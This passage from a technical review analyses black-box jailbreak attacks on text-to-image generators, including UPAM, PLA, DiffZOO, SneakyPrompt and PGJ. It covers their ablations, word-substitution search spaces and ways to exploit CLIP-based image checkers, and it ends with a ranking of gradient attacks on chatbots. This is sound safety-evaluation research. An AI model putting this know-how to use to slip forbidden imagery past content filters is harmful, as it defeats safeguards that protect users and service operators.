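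Peng and colleagues removed both terms at once by leaving out the second stage of UPAM's training. In the retrieval test on the DALL·E substitute, the correct description then ranked first out of 100 for 23.3% of prompts, compared with 38.4% for the complete method. In both cases, the prompts were equally far from the original wording and read equally naturally. The similarity stage apparently changed what the prompts depicted.

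The rewriter's score of 23.3% after learning only from pass/deny feedback is surprisingly high. A random guess would be right 1% of the time, and RIATIG, which uses CLIP similarity throughout its search, reached about 9%. The first stage doesn't reward preserving meaning, so some of the meaning must have survived because the rewriter still worked from the original prompt. The method already outperformed its competitors before CLIP added 15 points.

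### Similarity against the image checker

A picture that looks more like a teddy bear has a lower loss but is more likely to be withheld. This conflict is easiest to see when the image checker also uses CLIP. Suppose the checker stores the vector for "teddy bear" and withholds any picture whose cosine with it exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If the original prompt is "a teddy bear", its vector is nearly the same, so the text term for any picture that passes is at least about $1 - \theta$, or 0.72 for a threshold of 0.28. The rewriter can lower the text term to about this limit, but the checker withholds pictures that would lower it further.

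The checker restricts the image term less than the text term. In the three-coordinate example, suppose the checker stores (1, 0, 0) with a threshold of 0.5. It withholds both returned pictures and even the target, because each has a cosine of 0.6 with the stored vector. The best picture that just passes is at about (0.5, 0.87, 0). Its text term is 0.5, the lowest the threshold allows, but its image term is only 0.007. The total of 0.507 is lower than for either of the withheld pictures, because the picture's closer match to the target's brown plush makes up for its being less recognisably a bear. This may be another reason the image term contributes more to PLA, at least with checkers that store vectors for written concepts.

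The checker in Peng and colleagues' experiments instead stores vectors of "harmful" pictures. A returned picture that closely resembles the target photograph is then likely to resemble a stored picture too, so the image term loses much of its advantage.

UPAM handles the conflict with the gradient correction described earlier, which removes the component that crosses the boundary between "pass" and "deny" in either direction. If a step towards greater similarity also led further away from refusals, UPAM would discard the part that led away, which keeps the rewriter close to the boundary.

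Peng and colleagues' results allow a rough division of the gain between the similarity loss and this correction.

| Version of UPAM | Right description first | Right description in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No similarity stage | 23.3% | 28.4% |
| Similarity stage without the correction | 33.8% | 35.1% |
| Similarity stage with the correction | 38.4% | 41.8% |

By the stricter measure, the uncorrected similarity loss provides about 11 of the 15 points and the correction fewer than five. By the looser measure, they contribute almost equally. The conflict is evidently real, but similarity training helps even without the correction.

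The retrieval test gives a refused prompt a score of zero, so it can't show whether the uncorrected version received fewer pictures or worse ones. Without the correction, the prompts' similarity to the originals doubled, which suggests that the rewriter was drifting back towards the original wording. The surest way to get a picture that CLIP matches with "a teddy bear" is to write "a teddy bear", and the word list blocks that prompt before an image is generated. Some of the conflict may therefore be with the prompt filter.

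*Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Peng, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents an extended version of UPAM that matches the right description for 38.6% of prompts. The extended method adds a step that changes how prompts are written, yet its results without the similarity stage and without the correction are identical to the earlier ones to the second decimal place, so they can't count as a second, independent measurement of either effect.

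PLA has no such correction. When the service refuses a prompt, Lyu and colleagues compute the loss on the black image it returns, so the penalty for a refusal depends on how CLIP scores a black image and may not be large. If a black image had a loss of 1.30 and an off-topic picture that passed had a loss of 1.40, training would push the rewriter towards refusals. A tester could avoid this by setting the penalty directly, as SneakyPrompt does.

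### How much the attacker and the target share

Many of these experiments use CLIP in both the system being tested and the scoring of its output. Stable Diffusion 1.5 interprets prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and its built-in safety checker compares CLIP vectors. A tester who scores images with CLIP is therefore measuring progress against the safety checker with a related model, and possibly with the same encoder.

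Dang and colleagues object to a similar overlap in other attacks. They argue that methods such as Ring-A-Bell and QF-Attack, which construct their prompts from CLIP's text vectors, aren't strictly black-box, because CLIP's encoder is part of the generator under attack. Against a generator with a different text encoder, such a method becomes a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares prompts on one model and hopes that they work on another.

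The strict form of the objection doesn't apply to the loss in UPAM and PLA, because they use CLIP to score pictures that the service has returned, which anyone can do whatever encoder the service uses. DiffZOO, Dang and colleagues' own method, also needs an outside model, a classifier that recognises inappropriate pictures. A weaker form of the objection does apply. A tester who has the checker's own encoder can compute the vector the checker bases its decision on, and lacks only the stored vectors and the threshold. Success under these conditions may not carry over to a checker that represents pictures differently.

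It's hard to predict which way the difference would go. With a shared encoder, the tester knows what the checker measures, which should help. But sharing also maximizes the conflict between similarity and the checker, since both depend on the same cosines. With a different checker, a picture might match "teddy bear" in CLIP but nothing in particular in the checker. The image check that OpenAI described in September 2026 relies on a model trained to reason, so results against a CLIP threshold are weak evidence about it either way.

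A separate concern is the similarity between the auxiliary model and the model under attack. Lyu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce target images and attacked version 1.5, a closely related model that tends to generate similar images. The rewriter's targets were therefore images that the attacked model could generate easily. A tester of a closed service would not have such a closely related model available.

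Lyu and colleagues repeated their main experiments with PixArt as the auxiliary model. PixArt is a diffusion model built on a transformer, a different kind of network from Stable Diffusion's. The table gives ASR-4 averaged over both versions of PLA, both prompt sets and all three checkers.

| Target | Stable Diffusion 1.4 as auxiliary | PixArt as auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.3% | 85.7% |
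| SDXL | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| SLD | 90.4% | 85.0% |

The drop ranged from 2.5 to 8.3 points across combinations of rewriter, prompt set and target, and PLA's averages stayed above those of every competing method. Of the three targets, version 1.5 had the smallest drop after the switch to PixArt, in both ASR-1 and ASR-4. It should have had the largest if PLA had depended on the similarity between versions 1.4 and 1.5. The auxiliary model evidently makes some difference, but it doesn't have to be closely related to the target.

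Switching to PixArt did not change the use of CLIP to measure similarity. A full test would also replace CLIP, ideally with a model that doesn't share its errors. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, may share some of them because of how its training data was selected. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that the two billion pairs in that dataset, LAION-2B, were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP models. Pairs that those models scored as poorly matched were therefore less likely to be used to train OpenCLIP.

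UPAM provides the best evidence that training against CLIP does more than raise CLIP scores. Its retrieval test uses ViLT, which has no part in the loss, yet the similarity stage still raised the test score by 15 points. If the rewriter had only found images that CLIP overrates, the ViLT-based score should have risen little or not at all.

### Where the cosine can mislead

CLIP's training does little to make it sensitive to word order. A text encoder that registers which words a caption contains but ignores their order would give "a dog chasing a teddy bear" and "a teddy bear chasing a dog" the same vector. If both captions appeared in one batch, the correct one could get a probability of at most 50%, which adds about 0.69 to the image-to-text half of the loss for that picture. But batches are drawn from internet data, where such pairs should be rare. If this happened to one picture in 10,000,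 learning word order would reduce the average loss by only about 0.00007.

The same reasoning applies to attributes. "A red bear on a blue bench" and "a blue bear on a red bench" contain the same words, and an encoder that represents only which colours and objects are present can distinguish either one from a caption about pizza. This is a reason to expect a weakness, but its size hasn't been measured here, and CLIP's encoders may learn more about arrangement than the loss requires. Where the weakness exists, the text term will be the same for both arrangements, so it will give the rewriter no signal to correct the colours. The image term can help only if the image encoder represents which colour belongs to which object.

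CLIP can also give a high score to a picture that lacks the content. Radford and colleagues report that it learned to read text in pictures during training, without being taught to. *Parrot Captions* attributes this to captions that repeat words visible in the picture. A photograph of a shop sign that reads "TEDDY BEAR" could therefore match the prompt "a teddy bear" well. The image term offers some protection here, because the target shows a bear and no lettering. A CLIP-based checker could make the same mistake and withhold the photograph.

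A rewriter has fewer ways to exploit such errors than an attacker who can raise the cosine similarity with invisible pixel changes. The rewriter controls only the prompt, and the generator turns every prompt into a fairly ordinary picture. Any false matches found in training must therefore be pictures the generator draws anyway, such as signs, toys in the wrong colour or scenes with the right objects in the wrong places.

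The published tests would miss many of these errors. In UPAM's retrieval test, the 99 wrong descriptions are chosen at random, so few of them are likely to differ from the right one only in word order or in which object has which colour. A picture of a blue bear on a red bench could easily count as a success for the caption "a red bear on a blue bench". PLA's automatic judges check whether a picture contains nudity or violence, which is a weaker requirement than showing the scene in the prompt.

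How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a service bans teddy bears, generating one in the wrong colour still shows that the safeguards failed, which is what the tester wanted to find out. But both groups also require a successful prompt to keep the meaning of the original. A loss that can't distinguish the two benches can't enforce that requirement, and neither can a judge with the same limitation.

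## Is the space of word substitutions too small?

Lyu and colleagues attribute the weakness of word substitution to its "limited search space". This could mean that the space contains few prompts, or that none of its prompts work, however many there are. Lyu and colleagues don't distinguish between the two, but they also write that SneakyPrompt "requires extensive exploration of potential candidates", which suggests that its space isn't small. The distinction matters because a tester can enlarge a small space by adding almost any words, but a space without a working prompt needs different words.

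### Counting the prompts

If a prompt has $W$ words and each has $T$ candidate replacements, every position has $T+1$ options, including the original word. Yoo and colleagues therefore give the number of altered prompts as

$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

The table applies this to a 12-word prompt. The first number of candidates comes from an experiment by Berger and colleagues, and the second lies within the range that Dang and colleagues tried with DiffZOO. The third assumes that any of the 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary can go in any position, and that each word is one token.

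| Candidates per word | Different prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.72 on average | about 670 |
| 20 | about 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| any other token | about 10⁵⁶ |

A tester could try all 670 prompts in an afternoon. At one query per second, 7 × 10¹⁵ prompts would take more than 200 million years. If a substitution search with 20 candidates per word fails, it still has prompts left to try, so either none of the prompts works or the search didn't find the ones that do.

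The largest space, unrestricted substitution, contains every possible 12-token prompt, including every paraphrase a rewriter could produce at that length. A rewriter can still write longer prompts. Even a single word has many possible replacements. SneakyPrompt builds them from pieces of words, and there are 2.4 billion ways to pair two pieces from CLIP's vocabulary.

### A large space with nothing in it

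Suppose a 12-word prompt about a teddy bear contains one word on the filter's list, and the tester has 20 candidate substitutes for each word. If all 20 substitutes for the listed word are also on the list, the filter blocks all 7 × 10¹⁵ possible prompts. Adding one unlisted substitute for that word would create only about 5% more prompts, but all of them would pass the filter. A tester who changed only that word would find one within 21 queries. The picture would also have to show a bear, and the candidate sets might likewise lack the words needed to meet that condition.

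Some researchers on text classifiers try to prove that a space of substitutions contains no successful attack. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) presents a defence meant to certify a classifier against every combination of synonyms, where a word's synonyms are its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. If the certificate holds for a text, no search through those synonyms can succeed, even if there are trillions of combinations.

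If a space contains working prompts, their share matters more to a simple search than the total number of prompts. If a share $\rho$ of the prompts works, a tester who draws prompts at random needs $1/\rho$ queries on average. If one prompt in 50 works, the tester needs an average of 50 queries, whether the space contains 670 prompts or 7 × 10¹⁵. Adding prompts helps this tester only if the new ones work more often than the existing ones.

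### Too few neighbours to search

Berger and colleagues ran a set of attacks in a very small search space and again in a much larger one. They attacked two BERT classifiers, one for film reviews and one that decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the constrained setting, a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. The whole text also had to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The unconstrained setting dropped these checks, but replacements still came from each word's 50 nearest neighbours.

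They compared DiscreteZOO, which estimates a gradient from neighbouring words, with established searches and some deliberately crude ones. The simplest went through the word positions once in random order, tried one random candidate at each and kept it if the classifier's score improved. One variant always chose the closest allowed neighbour, and another the farthest. A fourth search kept drawing random candidates until the label changed or it ran out of queries, and could change the same word more than once.

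| Method | Reviews, constrained | Reviews, unconstrained | Sentence pairs, constrained | Sentence pairs, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6% | 100.0% | 19.9% | 100.0% |
| Beam, eight versions kept | 21.8% | 100.0% | 20.1% | 100.0% |
| Genetic | 19.4% | 99.6% | 19.7% | 99.9% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% | 97.9% | 21.2% | 98.1% |
| Random, repeated | 17.3% | 98.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
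| Random, one pass | 11.5% | 68.3% | 10.1% | 70.0% |
| Farthest, one pass | 12.3% | 78.3% | 11.6% | 81.0% |
| Closest, one pass | 11.1% | 55.5% | 7.9% | 58.0% |

With the constraints applied, the non-random searches had nearly the same success rates. The particle swarm beat DiscreteZOO by 1.6 points on film reviews but used 2,456 queries per success, compared with DiscreteZOO's 33. On sentence pairs, DiscreteZOO had the highest success rate by about one point. Drawing words at random until an attack succeeded came within five points of the best method on both datasets.

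Berger and colleagues explain this by counting neighbours. Their embedding space contains 65,713 tokens, and at a cosine similarity of 0.9 the average token has only 0.72 neighbours. Tokens with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of tokens have any. A few texts whose words have many neighbours raise the average to 670 prompts. A 12-word text with three replaceable words and 2.63 candidates for each has about 47 variants, and the other two checks remove some of those.

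DiscreteZOO could sample up to ten neighbours per word in this setting, so it would usually have tested every allowed replacement before it needed a gradient estimate. Its three runs on film reviews gave the same success rate despite the random sampling. The space was too small here in the sense that it contained too few texts. For almost four-fifths of the reviews, none of these searches found an adversarial version, and they had very little left to try.

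### When the limits come off

Without the constraints, almost every search method works. On film reviews, DiscreteZOO reached a 97.9% success rate with an average of 119 queries, greedy search reached 100% with 1,112, and repeated random sampling reached 98.7% with 16.

However, the random method had an advantage because it could choose words well outside the original 50. Each time it returned to a position, it drew from the neighbours of the word currently there. It changed 37.5% of the words in a review, compared with 17.8% for DiscreteZOO and 9.2% for greedy search. With over a third of its words replaced and no check on meaning, a review may no longer mean the same thing.

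Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found this problem even in attacks with constraints. Two leading synonym-substitution methods often changed the meaning of the text, and they introduced grammatical errors in 38% of cases. When the constraints were tightened to better preserve meaning and grammar, the success rate fell by over 70 percentage points. A success rate near 100% without constraints is therefore weak evidence that the space contains many genuine adversarial texts.

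Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box search. The constraints leave almost no substitutions to choose from, and when they are removed, almost any substitution works, so neither setting can reveal the advantage of a better search method.

The paper's appendix reports a more informative setting, with both similarity thresholds lowered to 0.7. On film reviews, beam search then reached 90.2%, greedy search 84.6%, repeated random sampling 63.9% and DiscreteZOO 60.5%. A ranked search that used about as many queries as DiscreteZOO reached 78.8%. So, at least on film reviews, simple heuristics come close to the best methods at the two extremes but fall well short in between. On sentence pairs, however, repeated random sampling stayed within six points of beam search. DiscreteZOO still sampled no more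 than ten neighbours per word, although the looser threshold allowed more, and its gradient estimates didn't make up for the candidates it hadn't tried.

The source of the candidates can matter as much as the threshold. Yoo and colleagues attacked the same kind of film-review classifier with words from neighbours in an embedding space, from HowNet, and from WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms.

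| Source of candidates | Least successful search | Greedy search | Most successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding neighbours | 17.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| WordNet | 53.4% | 59.4% | 65.8% |
| HowNet | 48.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

Replacing the embedding neighbours with HowNet's words raised greedy search's success rate by 58 points. Changing the search method while keeping the embedding neighbours changed the rate by less than five points. The choice of search method matters more in the larger spaces, which is consistent with the results at a threshold of 0.7. But these figures don't show how much of HowNet's gain came from having more candidates and how much from having better ones. HowNet seems to have supplied more words as well as different ones, since greedy search made 214 queries per success with HowNet and 35 with embedding neighbours. The three word sources also came with slightly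 different checks.

### More candidates on an image generator

Dang and colleagues increased the number of candidate replacements from BERT from 10 to 35 per word and changed nothing else. They found no significant improvement in DiffZOO's success rate against a version of Stable Diffusion protected by SLD, although the change makes the search space for a 12-word prompt about 1.5 million times larger.

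This is the most direct evidence against the idea that substitution fails on image generators for lack of prompts, but it is less decisive than it looks. With 20 candidates per word, DiffZOO already succeeded on all the violent prompts against this safeguard, so more candidates per word could not have raised that rate. Only the success rate on prompts about nudity, which was 65%, could have risen. With 100 prompts, a rate like that varies by about five points by chance, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

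There are two plausible explanations for why adding more words suggested by BERT doesn't help much. BERT suggests words that fit the surrounding sentence, and those it ranks between 11th and 35th may be no better at getting past the safeguard than its first ten. Alternatively, the extra words may include good ones that DiffZOO didn't find because it stops after a fixed number of rounds.

*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for language models that classify text. The attack succeeded more often when it could choose from more synonyms per word and change more words, provided the text was long enough. The two findings are compatible because an attack on a classifier may start with so few acceptable synonyms that none works until another is added, whereas DiffZOO had about three trillion versions of a 12-word prompt even with ten candidates per word.

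Tian and colleagues claim that the search space of BSPA, their retrieval method, is "over twice as extensive" as those of other black-box methods, but they don't define the space or give a count. Doubling would also be a very small change for a space of this kind. If a 12-word prompt has 20 candidates per word, adding two more for each word nearly triples the number of possible prompts.

The closest reported measurement is the number of distinct tokens in 12,155 generated prompts. BSPA's prompts contained 7,052, about 8% more than the 6,513 produced by a language model without a retrieved word. This count measures how varied the prompts were, not how many each method could have written. More varied prompts also didn't always succeed more often. A set of 12,155 explicit titles from the web had only 6,192 distinct tokens but succeeded 10.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the language model's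 prompts. None of the methods compared was a substitution search, so the comparison can't show that substitution has the smaller space.

### Choosing words by what they look like

Synonyms are unlikely to get past a filter that compares meanings. SneakyPrompt's word pieces avoid this problem, but the search then needs feedback to find out which ones produce the right picture.

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, choose candidates by appearance instead. Their method, PGJ, which they presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, asks a language model for a word or short phrase that names something different but would look much the same in a picture. If $P$ stands for how a thing looks and $M$ for what its name means, a replacement $b$ for a word $a$ should satisfy

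$$\text{sim}\big(P(a), P(b)\big) \approx 1, \qquad \text{sim}\big(M(a), M(b)\big) \ll 1.$$

RIATIG compares images only after the generator has produced them. PGJ accounts for appearance when choosing the words, so it doesn't query the target while preparing a prompt.

Huang and colleagues tested each method's 100 prompts on five commercial image generators and one open model, SDXL. On average, PGJ's prompts got past the safeguards 91.5% of the time and SneakyPrompt's 54%. Every method scored 100% on SDXL, so that result doesn't help compare them. Without it, the averages are about 90% and 45%. PGJ made one attempt per prompt without feedback, so its success must have come from words better suited to passing the filters, rather than from more tries or a cleverer search.

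The comparison with SneakyPrompt is somewhat unfair because Huang and colleagues sent the same 100 SneakyPrompt prompts to all six generators, so SneakyPrompt's agent couldn't learn from each generator's responses as designed. PGJ can also replace a word with a phrase, which gives it more freedom than one-for-one substitution, though it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Success in this test also meant only that the prompt got through. Huang and colleagues separately scored the picture's similarity to the original prompt, and the averages were about 0.33 for PGJ and 0.31 for SneakyPrompt. The results tables include no score for an unrelated picture, so it is hard to judge how close a match 0.33 is. PGJ's pictures are also supposed to show something that only resembles the forbidden subject, so for the teddy-bear service, a judge would have to decide whether a convincing lookalike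 counts as a bear.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the choice of words. Huang and colleagues tested the same method on the same prompts and the same service, DALL·E 3, with replacements from three different language models. Averaged over five kinds of forbidden content, the success rates were 77.0%, 83.6% and 89.8%. The similarity scores fell from 0.39 to 0.38 and 0.36, so part of the gain may have come from replacements that moved further from the original subject. Huang and colleagues consider the results for the three models similar, but the success rates for sexual content ranged from 48.5% to 79.5%.

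Whether a suitable word exists also depends on the subject and the filter. In the larger test, with 1,000 prompts, PGJ succeeded on 57.0% of the sexual prompts with DALL·E 2 and 60.5% with DALL·E 3, while its success rates in the other four categories ranged from 78.0% to 99.5% across the two services. Either sexual content has fewer good lookalikes or OpenAI guarded against it more closely. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general language model, check the same prompts for harmful content. It missed 12.2% of the originals and 43.8% of the rewritten versions, so it still caught more than half of PGJ's prompts. A set of candidate words that includes one that gets past a particular filter may include none that gets past a filter that considers the whole request.

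### What carries over from classifiers

The classifier experiments show that the candidate words and the search method are separate causes of failure, and that either can be the main one. A single success rate can be misleading because greedy search's success rate on film reviews ranged from 20.6% to 100%, depending on which words it could use. This applies to image generators too, because a search can't return a prompt that its candidate sets don't contain.

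The success rates don't carry over to attacks on image generators. The search space was most clearly too small when each replacement had to mean nearly the same thing as the original word. Those attacks have no reason to follow that rule, so the average of 0.72 neighbours doesn't show how many prompts SneakyPrompt or DiffZOO can choose from.

The near-perfect unconstrained results are no better a guide. An attack on a film-review classifier only has to switch the text from one label to the other, while an image prompt has to meet three conditions at once. If half of all random variants passed the filter, a tenth of those produced a recognisable bear and half of those pictures passed the checker, only one variant in 40 would work. The classifiers also returned a probability after every query, which even the random methods used to decide which changes to keep. A search against a service that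 returns only a refusal has no such scores, so it may miss working prompts that the scores would have led it to.

For image generators, researchers could distinguish between these explanations with fairly little effort by checking whether a substitution method's candidate sets could have produced the successful prompts from a trained rewriter such as PLA. If so, the substitution search missed working prompts that were available to it. If not, the result would be less conclusive, because the candidate sets might still contain other prompts that work.

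## How much of the reported gain comes from the gradient?

DiffZOO, PLA and UPAM all use estimated gradients, and they beat earlier substitution methods in their developers' tests. The gradient explains these gains only if the methods were otherwise alike. The cleanest comparison is for DiffZOO, because Dang and colleagues also tested a version that picks replacement words at random.

### DiffZOO with and without its gradient

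DiffZOO gives each word a replacement probability and adjusts it using a zeroth-order estimate of the gradient. DiffZOO-Lite draws new probabilities at random instead of adjusting the old ones. Both versions use the same candidate sets and try the same number of finished prompts. Dang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion with six safeguards that act inside the generator. Three are versions of SLD, and the other three remove a concept by changing the generator's parameters. The table gives success rates averaged over the six safeguards, for 100 prompts about nudity and 100 about violence.

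| Method | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, unchanged | 21.3% | 5.7% |
| SneakyPrompt | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 48.7% | 23.2% |
| DiffZOO-Lite (random) | 49.8% | 80.2% |
| DiffZOO | 58.3% | 93.3% |

Random substitution accounts for most of the improvement over the original prompts: 28.5 of 37 points for nudity and 74.5 of 88 for violence. Part of that gain comes from trying many prompts and keeping one that works. The gradient updates add 8.5 points for nudity and 13 for violence.

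Dang and colleagues report that DiffZOO leads Ring-A-Bell, which builds its prompts from CLIP's text vectors, by 8.5 points. But the preprint gives Ring-A-Bell an average of 42.67% for nudity, which would make the lead 15.7 points. That average also seems to be a mistake, since the six results behind it average 48.67%, which would make the lead 9.7 points. The 8.5 points match only the margin over the random version, so they are a fair estimate of what the updates added. The abstract of the 2025 published version still wrongly describes them as a lead over "previous works".

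The gain is probably not due to chance. DiffZOO beat the random version under all six safeguards for both concepts, by 4 to 23 points. When Dang and colleagues added Stable Diffusion's image checker to three of the safeguards, both methods succeeded less often, but the average margins stayed almost the same, at about 9 points for nudity and 14 for violence.

However, DiffZOO used more queries than the random version because it needs extra ones for every gradient estimate, and it took 14 to 18 times as long. If time is roughly proportional to queries, the random version could have repeated its whole search 17 more times on the nudity prompts with the same number of queries. To match DiffZOO, it would have had to succeed on about 17% of the prompts it had failed on, which takes a success rate of only about 1% per repeat. On the violence prompts, it would have needed about 8% per repeat. The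 remaining prompts are harder, so even these low rates aren't guaranteed, but they seem achievable.

DiffZOO also wastes some of its queries, because the printed algorithm checks for success only among the prompts it draws after each update. If one of the many prompts used to estimate the gradient succeeds, the search continues anyway. A random search with the same number of queries would check every prompt it tried.

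The tests on online services don't show any benefit from the gradient. Dang and colleagues used 20 prompts per concept and older, openly available versions of the two services' models.

| Test | Random | DiffZOO |
|---|---|---|
| Stability.ai, nudity | 70% | 55% |
| Stability.ai, violence | 95% | 70% |
| DALL·E 2, nudity | 60% | 65% |
| DALL·E 2, violence | 90% | 85% |

The random version succeeded on 63 of the 80 prompts in total and DiffZOO on 55. With so few prompts, the difference could be chance, so it doesn't show that the gradient made things worse.

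### Why the older methods score so low

SneakyPrompt did worse on nudity than the unchanged prompts, probably because the safeguards in this test accept every prompt and tone down the picture instead. SneakyPrompt replaces words that might trigger a filter. With no filter to get past, the replacements can only make the picture less like the one the prompt described.

SneakyPrompt's score also depends on who runs the test. Dang and colleagues report success rates of 7% to 21% on nudity and 2% to 18% on violence with the three versions of SLD. Lyu and colleagues report ASR-1 values of 26% and 37% with SLD, even though their pictures also had to pass an image checker. The two groups chose different prompts from the same collection and used different judges. The gap between their results is often larger than the 8.5 points at issue.

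Tuning may add to the difference. Dang and colleagues chose DiffZOO's learning rate and number of candidates by experiment, but ran SneakyPrompt with the settings in its published code. Tuning affects the comparison with DiffZOO-Lite, the random version, less because the two versions share most of their settings. DiffZOO-Lite is therefore a much better guide to the value of the gradient than any of the older attacks.

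### PLA and its estimator

PLA's lead over word substitution is much larger. With SDXL and the built-in checker, Lyu and colleagues report an ASR-4 on nudity of 95.4% for PLA, 23.3% for SneakyPrompt and 73.0% for MMA-Diffusion, a white-box attack. On violence, PLA reached 91.7%, SneakyPrompt 34.5% and MMA-Diffusion 75.9%.

The two black-box methods, PLA and SneakyPrompt, differ in at least three ways besides the gradient. PLA uses a language model to write the prompt, while SneakyPrompt fills gaps with pieces of words. PLA also has a target picture from an auxiliary model, while SneakyPrompt compares its pictures only with the text. PLA can also change the whole sentence. The 72-point gap on nudity reflects all of these differences together.

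Lyu and colleagues varied the estimator while keeping the rest of PLA the same. The complete version extends the plain SPSA formula by keeping part of each earlier step, much as UPAM does, and by adding what they call a "restart" for cases where every request fails.

| Estimator | Nudity, ASR-4 | Nudity, ASR-1 | Violence, ASR-4 | Violence, ASR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.4% | 76.2% | 91.7% | 70.2% |
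| Without the restart | 78.3% | 53.9% | 70.1% | 58.2% |
| Without earlier steps | 58.4% | 41.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |

Changing how PLA computes the gradient lowers its result by up to 39 points, but the restart suggests that this drop may not be strong evidence for the gradient. The estimate is zero when both altered rewriters receive only the black pictures that the service returns for refused prompts. At the start of training there is no earlier step to fall back on, so PLA makes no progress. Lyu and colleagues solve this by replacing the black pictures with random noise before they compute the loss.

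Suppose the two noise pictures have losses of 1.32 and 1.30. The estimate is no longer zero and favours the second rewriter. But the service refused both, and a fresh pair of noise pictures could just as easily have favoured the first. The rewriter therefore takes a random step, which can still help by moving it away from a point where everything fails. But the 17 points that the restart adds for nudity and the 22 for violence come from this random step, not from information about which rewriter was better.

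The value of keeping earlier steps may have a similar explanation. Lyu and colleagues write that when a new estimate is zero, the previous step carries over unchanged, although by their printed formula it would shrink each time. A rewriter that repeats one step 100 times ends up 100 steps from its start, while one that takes 100 steps in unrelated directions typically ends up only about 10 steps away. Repeating steps could therefore be enough to move PLA out of a region of refusals that the plain estimator is slow to leave. Keeping earlier steps also makes the estimates less noisy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

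With the plain estimator, PLA falls below MMA-Diffusion but stays ahead of SneakyPrompt by 35 points on nudity and 18 points on violence. PLA therefore keeps between a third and a half of its lead over SneakyPrompt with a much worse estimator. The remaining lead doesn't measure what PLA's other features contribute, because the plain estimator still gets some information from the returned images. Measuring that contribution would require letting the untrained rewriter write as many prompts as PLA uses in training and counting how many succeed. The paper's main experiments don't include this run or any other gradient-free test with the same number of queries.

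The choice of language model matters in some cases. On DALL·E 3, PLA succeeded on 52.0% of the violence prompts with T5 and 36.8% with BERT, with the rest of the method unchanged. Ring-A-Bell reached 51.3% without any feedback from the service, slightly below PLA with T5 and well above PLA with BERT. These figures come from 20 prompts. On the nudity prompts, both versions of PLA beat every other method, with 45.1% for BERT and 38.2% for T5, compared with 30.3% for the next best method.

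It's also hard to tell how stable the main results are, because the results tables don't show how much they varied between runs. A single run with 100 prompts can only give a whole-number percentage for ASR-4, so figures such as 95.37% are presumably averages over several runs. A difference of 37 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be.

### UPAM against methods built for another task

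In Peng and colleagues' tests on harmless classes with the DALL·E substitute, the retrieval model ranked the right description first for 38.4% of UPAM's prompts and 8.7% of RIATIG's. RIATIG was the best of the six competing methods, and the other five scored between 0.5% and 5.1%. UPAM scored 40.5% and RIATIG 8.6% on the DALL·E 2 substitute, and 36.2% and 7.8% on the Imagen substitute.

These competing methods were designed to fool a text filter or a text classifier, not an image checker. A method could therefore fail on many prompts because of the image checker, and those failures would be little evidence of how well it searches.

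TextFooler is an especially poor fit because it keeps the text close in meaning to the original, and that meaning is what a prompt filter checks for. Peng and colleagues also stopped any search that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure. TextFooler's searches averaged 589 seconds, so nearly all of them must have run close to the limit.

The time limit can't explain RIATIG's low score in the same way. Its searches took 302 seconds on average, so at most about half of them can have reached the 600-second limit. The rest finished in time. Since fewer than 9% of all the prompts succeeded, at least 41% finished and still failed, either because the image checker withheld their pictures or because the pictures didn't match the descriptions.

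About half of UPAM's 30-point lead over RIATIG was already present after the first training stage, before training used the image-similarity loss. That stage estimates its own gradient by averaging over failed random changes to the adapter. A simpler method would make the same random changes and keep the first one that passes. Peng and colleagues don't report testing this method, so the first stage may have worked because of the averaging or just because it tried many random changes.

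### What an exact gradient adds

A black-box tester can only approximate a gradient, so experiments with exact gradients give some idea of the most a better estimate could achieve. The broadest comparison is in *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms for open language models. It ranks 33 existing methods and variants, which the agents used as their starting point.

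Each method had to find 15 tokens that would make a chatbot reply with ten randomly chosen tokens. The loss falls as the model assigns those ten tokens a higher probability. The target tokens form no meaningful text, so a method can't succeed by guessing what kind of request a chatbot tends to follow. The ranking is based on each method's average loss over five models with roughly two to eight billion parameters.

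Every method had the same budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters, *Claudini* counts $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass and another $4N$ for a backward pass. For seven billion parameters and 25 tokens, the budget allows about 290,000 forward passes. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use as many operations as three forward passes. A search that tests 100 replacements for each gradient therefore uses only about 3% of its budget on gradients.

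| Rank | Method | Use of the gradient | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-GCG-LSGM | to choose tokens to test | 3.23 |
| 8 | GCG | to choose tokens to test | 4.43 |
| 9 | PGD | to adjust blends of tokens | 4.44 |
| 10 | ADC | to adjust blends of tokens | 4.47 |
| 20 | AutoPrompt | to choose tokens to test | 9.24 |
| 22 | LLS | none | 10.51 |
| 24 | Gumbel-softmax attack | to adjust blends of tokens | 11.01 |
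| 27 | PRS | none | 12.33 |
| 33 | COLD-Attack | to adjust blends of tokens | 17.77 |

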